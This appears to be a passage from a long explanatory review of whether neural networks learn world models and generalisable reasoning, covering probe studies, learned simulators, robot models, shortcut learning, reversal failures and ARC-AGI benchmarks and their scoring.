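| Training routes | Corners read reliably | Streets recovered by a probe | Success under detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

For the networks in the top two rows, the original conclusion that their map is incoherent seems right. Shortest routes reveal little about most streets, whereas a random walk shows what every turn does. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

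Changing the training objective can help too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size and found that the added objective raised the share of streets a probe recovered from 82% to 95%, but raised success under detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

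### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its path. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains why the path is an ellipse, and it also applies when something disturbs the planet. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network learns a fit like Kepler's or a law like Newton's. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

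They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, which Newton's law says is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

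Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of this task to three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they may have had trouble recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

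*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its input format. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and the network began training with no information about which symbols were neighbours. Even after training, its internal positions were too distorted to give accurate distances. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

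What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, the researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, which are enough to work out how a planet is moving but not to trace its orbit, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

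The network that saw 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting a long curve averages out noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method. The difference between the methods matters when something disturbs the orbit. If a sudden push makes a planet in a circular orbit 20% faster, by Newton's law it will swing out to about 2.6 times its original distance from the sun. A program that continues the old circle will miss this, and one that fits a single ellipse to positions from before and after the push will be wrong until the old positions drop out of its input. A program that computes forces can predict the new path from just two positions after the push.

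Liu, Sanborn and colleagues suggest that a force-based network would handle unfamiliar cases better, but they did not test this. Their probes show that the force is in the network's activations, but do not show that the network uses it. Every planet in their data orbited the same sun, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

### Learned simulators

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks predict symbols, but an agent with a camera has to predict images, and most of an image is irrelevant to what the agent does. One approach is to predict a latent state, a compressed internal description, instead of pixels. In the Dreamer series, an agent learns such a model and then practises inside it. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned to mine diamonds in the game Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game during training. It got a diamond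 in fewer than one attempt in 100. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more selective model, DeepMind's MuZero, which predicts only the quantities it needs for planning.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also predict latent states, but never have to turn them back into images. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the later list from the earlier one. Training reduces

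‖ predictor(encoder(now), action) − encoder(later) ‖²,

where some versions leave out the action. This could go wrong in an obvious way: an encoder that gives the same output for every frame makes prediction perfect and useless. Researchers call this collapse, and training must include something to prevent it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 was trained in this way on video, and a robot that used it could move objects it had never seen before, according to the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

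Other systems generate the video itself. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic scene that a person or agent can move around in. The publication Transformer reports that agents can use these scenes for only a few minutes and can do little besides walk or jump. World Labs, which makes a similar system called the Real-Time Frame Model, says both Genie 3 and its own system produce "what a viewer would see, not what is". The head of Odyssey, another company in this field, compared current general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.

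A video generator can produce convincing videos with a poor model of physics. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simple simulations of moving and colliding objects. Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the videos followed the laws of motion closely. Outside that range, they did not, and larger models and more data barely helped. The generators seemed to copy the most similar training case. After training on only slow and fast balls, they made a ball of medium speed move slowly or fast. After training on red balls and blue squares, they turned a blue ball into a blue square. They did much better with new combinations of familiar objects if the training data included enough different combinations.

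### A robot in unfamiliar surroundings

For a robot, the question is whether prediction helps it act when its surroundings look different. The FastWAM network learns to predict video and robot actions together, but generates only the actions when controlling a robot. *CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds to FastWAM a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, which gives the network a description of recent frames, and a new component trained to predict how that description will change. "Causal" in the system's full name, Causal Semantic World Action Model, means that it uses only present and past frames and does not refer to interventions.

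They compared the two systems on 50 simulated two-armed tasks and on a real robot that sorted toys and folded towels. Both systems had already trained on robot data, including 5,000 hours for the parts they share. The real-robot figures below are averages over the two tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

| Test | FastWAM | CSWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, same plain scenes as in training | 76.7% | 84.5% |
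| Simulation, scenes with altered appearance | 10.2% | 45.2% |
| Robot in a new environment | 62.5% | 100% |
| Robot, new lighting and tabletop as well | 15% | 67.5% |
| Robot, new objects and containers as well | 5% | 42.5% |

The improvement is large, but CSWAM still folded the towel only twice in 20 attempts under the hardest conditions. Most of these changes affect how things look rather than how they behave, so the results are better evidence about the state description than about the model of what actions do. In a separate simulated benchmark, CSWAM succeeded 93% of the time when the lighting changed but only 52% when the robot started in a different position.

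It is also unclear which part of CSWAM accounts for its advantage. Removing the past frames lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points, and replacing V-JEPA with an encoder that treats each frame separately had a similar effect. The researchers ran these comparisons only with training data that already included altered scenes. With that data, which added 25,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, FastWAM succeeded in such scenes 91.8% of the time and CSWAM 94.3%. The gap between them shrank from 35 points to 2.5, though the scenes were no longer unfamiliar.

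### Abstraction, structure or scale?

Researchers disagree about what these systems lack. Yann LeCun, who developed the idea of JEPA and founded AMI Labs, argues that the main mistake is trying to predict every detail. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, he says that predicting each word works for text because there are finitely many words, but that nobody can compute a useful distribution over all possible video frames. Science avoids this problem by choosing what to ignore. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and quantity, without describing how each molecule moves. LeCun wants networks to learn such descriptions, predict the effects of possible actions in those terms, and search for actions that lead to a goal. He argues that a language model on its own lacks this search and has to be trained for every kind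 of situation it may meet.

CSWAM's results fit the first part of this argument, but a detail that is hard to predict may still be important. In the lamp room, the agent needs to know whether the door will be open, which nobody can predict. A JEPA has to balance keeping information against making prediction easy, so it may not keep the information about the door. As for search, agents built on language models can now write a simulator as a program and plan with it, as the card-game systems do, though they do not learn the kind of abstract description that LeCun has in mind.

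Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks an agent should start with structured models and use language to extend them. The central example in *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) is a program that looks at a stack of blocks, builds a rough 3D copy and simulates what happens next. Its predictions about whether the stack will fall match people's judgments. With no further training, it can also predict whether bumping the table will knock off more red blocks or yellow ones.

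Nobody could write such a program for every situation in advance, so Tenenbaum and colleagues have a language model write a small one when it is needed. Given the results of several canoe races, their prototype writes a program with variables such as strength and effort, and uses it to estimate each person's strength. If it is then given the fact that one competitor had a stomach virus, it adds illness to the program. Its answers were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words. The comparison measures agreement with people, who may be wrong, and Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. People wrote at least part of the code for the most accurate models, so it remains unclear how an agent would acquire the knowledge in that code itself.

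Tenenbaum's evidence against relying on scale is that language models perform unevenly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult American mathematics contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. That comparison is a year old, and much stronger models have replaced GPT-5.2. The comparison also doesn't show that a missing world model causes the unevenness.

Advocates of scale reply that predicting enough varied data forces a network to learn whatever structure the data have. They often cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power usually beat attempts to build in human ideas about thinking. *Transformer* finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, though some leaders of the companies doing it are unsure it will be enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that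 "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the advocates. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave more consistent probabilities than weaker language models. FastWAM jumped to 91.8% when it was trained on more varied data, with no change to its design. In the taxi and Othello experiments, networks trained on random moves learned more about the structure of their world than networks trained on purposeful moves.

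Size by itself did not help in the taxi experiments. Beckmann and colleagues compared the original random-walk network with one that had the same number of layers but only about a quarter of the width. Both had good internal maps, but the narrower one lost track of its position a third as often and completed 77.5% of trips with detours, against 63.1% for the original. Its advantage was in tracking its position, which a network must do however accurate its map is.

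## Why does learned reasoning fail on problems unlike those it was trained on?

Varied training helped the taxi and Othello networks, but a network can fail even when its training could have included any case. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained a network on puzzles in a very simple logic. It did almost perfectly on new puzzles generated in the same way, but badly on puzzles generated from the same logic in a different way.

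Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and some rules ("if smart and cautious, then sad"), and the task is to decide whether a further statement follows from them. This takes up to six reasoning steps like those used to work out which lamp was lit in the textbook's house. The network was BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads the whole puzzle and answers true or false without writing down any steps. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that lets BERT solve every puzzle of this kind, so the network was large enough for the task.

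Two methods generated the training puzzles. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random, then works out the answer. The answers-first method randomly assigns true or false to each statement, then picks rules consistent with those values. Either method can produce any puzzle the logic allows. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
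|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of both kinds gave good results on that mixture, but when the researchers slightly altered the answers-first method, accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The correct way to solve the puzzles is the same throughout, so the network must have learned something else.

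### Counting rules instead of applying them

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. One shortcut in these puzzles is the number of rules. Adding a rule can allow new conclusions but never invalidates existing ones, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more valid conclusions.

Suppose a puzzle has three statements: the plate is pressed, the lamp is lit, and the door is open. The first is given, and the question is whether the third follows. There are six possible rules of the form "if this, then that", such as "if the lamp is lit, then the door is open". The third statement follows if the puzzle includes the rule from plate to door, or both the rule from plate to lamp and the rule from lamp to door.

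| Rules in the puzzle | Possible puzzles | Puzzles where the door follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |

If all four puzzle sizes are equally common, a program that counts the rules without reading them, and answers "yes" whenever there are three or more, is right 74% of the time. Selecting puzzles so that half the answers are "yes" at every size lowers its accuracy to 50%, while a program that applies the rules still gets everything right.

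In the rules-first puzzles that Zhang and colleagues used, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of puzzles with 80. When they selected training puzzles to remove most of this correlation, accuracy on six-step answers-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. The network had therefore been relying on the number of rules, but this explains only part of the failure.

Removing every shortcut isn't practical. The number of facts in a puzzle and the average length of its rules are also shortcuts. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". In one group of these puzzles with the same average rule length and number of rules, the figure was 99.1%. Balancing that group would require discarding nearly all its "true" puzzles and starting with at least 55.6 times as many puzzles as are kept. There may be many more shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

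The shortcuts come from the puzzles, so training that credits only right answers encourages any learner to pick them up. This would apply to current language models trained that way, even though they are newer than BERT and write out their reasoning.

### Longer problems

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied tasks that combine many small steps, such as long multiplication. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved nearly all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written-out steps, and when they kept training it long after its scores had stopped improving, at a cost of up to $50,000.

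To see why, the researchers split each problem into its steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, 7 × 4 = 28, add 6 to get 34, and join the parts to get 343. They then checked how often the whole calculation leading up to each step had appeared in the training data. It had appeared much more often for problems the model got right. The model seemed to be matching pieces of calculation it had already seen, which works less well as problems grow and their pieces become rarer in the training data.

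The model also used shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (347 × 658 ends in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56), so a model can learn to predict it without learning to multiply. In one set of problems larger than those in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written steps with at least one error.

Errors also build up. Write ε for the chance of an error at each step, and c for the greatest chance that a calculation that has gone wrong gets back to the right value at the next step. Dziri and colleagues prove that after many steps the chance of a correct result is at most about

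c / (c + ε).

With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.001, this is 9%. They argued that c is usually tiny, because a model that starts from a wrong number can reach the right one only by luck. They therefore suggested that language models may be inherently limited on long problems.

That conclusion has not held up, because c need not be tiny. If a model checks its work and repairs half its errors at the next step, the limit with the same ε is 98%. By late 2025, models did check their work. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its answer breaks a condition of the puzzle and looks for another. A model can also write a program to do the multiplication. Models have since helped produce proofs that took far longer chains of reasoning than a three-digit product. In 2026, OpenAI's models proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down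 under an outside force, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions both results.

### Facts learned in one direction

A language model may be able to answer only one of the questions "What did Hawthorne compose?" and "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", whereas a knowledge base that contains composer(Hawthorne, *Abyssal Melodies*) can answer both. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as this one. Each fact was worded in 30 ways, but the name and the description ("the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*") always came in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it never could, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

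The likely reason is that such a model learns to predict each word from the words before it. Training on "Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the title more probable after the name, but it doesn't make the name more probable after the title.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid answering questions about private people.

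A model can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure is in how training stores facts in the weights, and different training can reduce it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversed questions. They also point out that ordinary training on huge amounts of text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many of them appear in only one order.

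### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant details

The reversal experiments changed the question. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, kept the question and changed its details. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. In harder versions, they added clauses that the solver has to use. In another version, they added a clause that makes no difference:

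> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. How many does he have?

The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two useful clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
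|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing names and numbers made little difference to the best models even in 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the drops in this column as statistically significant for most models, but acknowledge that they would not be significant under the test that Desi Ivanova and colleagues recommended. This dispute hardly matters for the last column, because the drops there are much too large to be noise.

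School problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, so using every number is a good shortcut in training. The results in the last column are what we would expect from a model that learned this shortcut. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, mostly didn't help. However, o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, did nearly as well on the problems with two more useful clauses as on the originals, and its remaining trouble was deciding which information mattered.

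Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, and suspected that more training data would not help. They tested models that their makers have long since replaced, as did the studies of multiplication and reversed facts. These studies identify mechanisms to look for in a newer model, but their percentages don't measure how often it fails.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

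In June 2025, several of the same Apple researchers extended the argument to models that reason at length. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) tested these models on puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they also began to reason for less time, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made little difference.

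Alex Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one. For 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, more than they were allowed to write. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, models could write one. The original study had also marked models wrong on some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, a small boat has to carry pairs of people across under certain restrictions, and a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across.

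Both criticisms are correct, but they don't account for all the failures. The models' accuracy had already fallen to zero at ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, listing them takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also solve a five-disk tower in 31 moves but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11, so that failure is hard to blame on length. River crossings of that size are probably much rarer in training data, though the study could not check this.

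The ten-disk failures look more like slips in execution than ignorance of the method. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 moves without an error. A person with pencil and paper would struggle too, and would do better to write a program. The puzzle therefore measures how reliably a model can carry out a known method step by step, which is a real but narrow ability.

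In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch so that they knew exactly what the networks had seen. The training problems used strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and the other rotates the string. The networks learned to write out the intermediate steps and were essentially perfect on the combinations of operations they had practised, but they almost never got the whole chain right on new combinations of the same operations. Strings or chains of a new length also caused failures. A little further training on the new kind of problem soon fixed the failures, which suggests that the networks had learned to handle more kinds of problem without learning a general method.

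This is the clearest evidence that written reasoning can fail outside its training data, because the researchers knew exactly what that data contained. It is also the easiest to overgeneralize. Training on only two operations puts little pressure on a network to learn how operations combine in general, whereas large language models are trained on a vast number of combinations. Training on varied combinations also helped the video generators handle new combinations of familiar objects.

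The taxi networks, whose training data was also known, show a different cause of failure. The network trained on random walks had learned a good map but tended to lose track of its location in rare situations. So a reasoner can fail on rare problems even if it has learned the right structure, and wrong answers alone don't easily distinguish this failure from one caused by a learned shortcut.

Even the best current models passed on fewer than half of the systems in the ACED test, where memory is little help. The stronger models seemed to have more trouble deciding what to test than interpreting the results. This fits o1-preview's answers, where deciding what was relevant was harder than following the steps.

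### Puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 so that preparation would not help. Each puzzle has its own rule, such as filling every closed shape with the colour of its border. The solver has to infer the rule from a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and has two attempts at each answer. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas such as objects, counting, and inside versus outside, which children have by about the age of four. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. At least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles without training.

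The best system in the 2025 contest solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Commercial models did better on a separate set, where ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Chollet and colleagues nevertheless concluded that these models' reasoning depends on what they know, much more than human reasoning does. In their view, a model could reliably handle a type of task if its training covered that area well and something could check its answers.

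Chollet and colleagues suspected that models' ARC scores partly reflected training on ARC data. The tests present each grid as digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is ARC's colour code. Its training data had evidently included a lot of ARC material. The private puzzles were not in that data, but if they resemble the public ones closely enough, a model trained on the public ones can become good at ARC puzzles in particular. Chollet and colleagues call this overfitting on knowledge. They could not tell whether it was deliberate or how much it had raised the scores.

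A lack of knowledge wasn't the only limit, though. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% with a harness, software that had the model propose a solution, check it and revise it. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so it had enough knowledge to solve many puzzles that it failed in a single run. The harness raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

Scores then rose quickly. IntuitionLabs lists 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 and 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March. In December, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% on the private set, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal. The contest's systems ran offline, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also notes, so they could not look anything up or send the puzzles to a company. With 120 private puzzles, chance could move a score by about five points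 either way, far less than the 67-point rise in a year.

One of the high-ranking systems, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), works much like the agents that write programs for their worlds. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on the contest's hardware. Several agents independently write and test programs to turn the example inputs into the example outputs. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many choices in design and training rather than to any one component.

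These results show that learned systems can work out a rule they have never seen, at least for rules of this kind, but not how much the systems depended on having seen thousands of similar rules. Much smaller systems give some indication. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, by looking for the shortest description of it. It solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its weights can't contain anything learned from earlier puzzles, although its designers knew what ARC puzzles look like. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. So some of the puzzles don't require the broad knowledge of a large language model, but nobody has come close to the top score without either a large model or extensive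 practice on similar puzzles.

### Puzzles from known causal models

An ordinary ARC puzzle doesn't show how its outputs were produced, and several rules may fit the examples. CausalARC, which Jacqueline Maasch, John Kalantari and Kia Khezeli introduced in 2025, generates each puzzle from a fully specified structural causal model. The same model can produce ordinary examples, examples after an intervention, and counterfactual examples.

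Suppose a grid has one cell each for the plate, the lamp and the door. Ordinary examples would fit both versions of the room, however many there were. But if someone sets the lamp cell to "lit" while the plate is up and the door cell stays "shut", that one example rules out the light sensor. A solver that understands this should get the next intervention right, while one that has only learned which cells tend to match will not. The designers can also vary how many examples of each kind they give to measure what a solver gains from each kind.

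Maasch and colleagues used the test in several ways, including having language models answer counterfactual questions, write programs for the puzzles and work out causal structure. Results varied a lot between models, and between tasks for the same model. The study was a proof of concept with 2025 models, so its main value is the method. Because the designers know the true causal model, they can say exactly how a test puzzle differs from the examples.

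### How can anyone show that a problem is new?

Companies train their models on huge collections of text that they don't publish, so outsiders usually can't check whether a test problem, or one very like it, was included. Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, can make memorised answers look like evidence of reasoning. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems and has memorised the answers to 30% of a test. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, and someone who sees only the score can't tell that memorisation added 12 points.

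Researchers look for indirect signs of contamination. In the arithmetic study, 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original, public problems than they typically did on the altered versions. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that many models did significantly worse on ARC puzzles that the organisers had held back than on public ones. Contamination would explain both gaps, but so would a difference in difficulty, and it is hard to make two sets of problems equally difficult.

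Keeping test puzzles secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but organisers have to send the puzzles to a commercial model to test it, and they could leak. ARC Prize therefore calls the set it uses for these models "semi-private" and keeps another for systems that run offline. Secrecy also can't prevent overfitting on knowledge, because a hidden puzzle may still be of a familiar kind. Generating fresh puzzles at random doesn't prevent it either, since a company can train on millions of puzzles from the same generator once it is public.

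When researchers train a network from scratch on known data, they can tell which problems are new to it. So far they have mostly done this with small networks, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

Open problems offer a different kind of test. The training data could not have included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. But it may well have included the methods used in the proof, and mathematics meets both conditions that Chollet and colleagues set out in 2025: a large written literature and a reliable way to check answers. Estimating how often a system succeeds on open problems would also require counting those it tried and failed to solve.

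## How well do AI agents learn games whose rules they are not told?

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. The earlier ARC puzzles include worked examples, but in these games a player learns only by acting and seeing what happens. Each game has its own rules and most of the games are secret, so an agent can't prepare for a particular one. The best language models scored below 1% at launch. By December one had scored 100%, although that figure depends partly on the software around the model.

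### What the player sees

In the games described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a list of allowed actions. These can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. After each action the player receives the new grid, or several grids in a row if something moves across the screen. Nothing changes between actions. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which cells belong together as an object, or what counts as winning. The models' instructions are "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", plus a few sentences on how to reply.

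Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, so players can work out the controls, and later levels require them to combine what they learned earlier. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that each game was new, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

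ARC Prize wants the games to test four abilities. In a game version of the room with the plate, the lamp and the door, the player would have to step on things to see what they do (exploration), work out that the plate opens the door (modelling), guess that the goal is to get through the door (goal-setting), and find a short way to do it, correcting the plan if something goes wrong (planning and execution). Goal-setting is the unusual one, because an agent could predict the room perfectly and still not know which state to aim for.

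Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. As with the earlier puzzles, the semi-private set is for commercial models and the private set is for the offline contest. The hidden games are harder than the public games, and the two groups' rules have little in common.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. The testers got the same information as the models, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers completed each game, though a typical person would not complete them all.

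### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes as the baseline for each level the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if their number is even). The agent's score for the level is then

(baseline actions / agent's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions. In its official tests ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the baseline, so a completed level is worth at least 4%.

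A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is a made-up game with five levels:

| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 |

The game score is (1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 15, or 37%. Even with perfect efficiency on the first four levels, the agent could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%. The overall score is the average over all games.

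OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester had an RHAE score of 48%. Players who give up lose the levels with the most weight, and squaring lowers the score for slow play, so RHAE is not the share of games an agent can solve.

An agent can also score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, because extra credit on some levels makes up for lower scores on others. If it scores 1.15 on each of the first four of five levels, it needs only 0.7 on the last, where it could take 47 actions against a baseline of 40.

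The scoring rules have also changed. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the median player took 10, an agent that took 10 would have scored 64% under the old rules and would score 100% now. The change barely affects a score of 0.5%, but it matters for high scores.

### The scores in 2026

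ARC Prize's official leaderboard uses only the semi-private games, and since September it has reported results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table gives the main semi-private scores. A dash means that neither ARC Prize nor the press reported a score.

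| Month | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Karten notes in *Continual Harness* that Opus 4.8 still held the record on 30 June. The last three rows are from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize published on 4 December.

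The big improvement came with Astra, which used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, raising the reasoning setting from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also reduced the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game.

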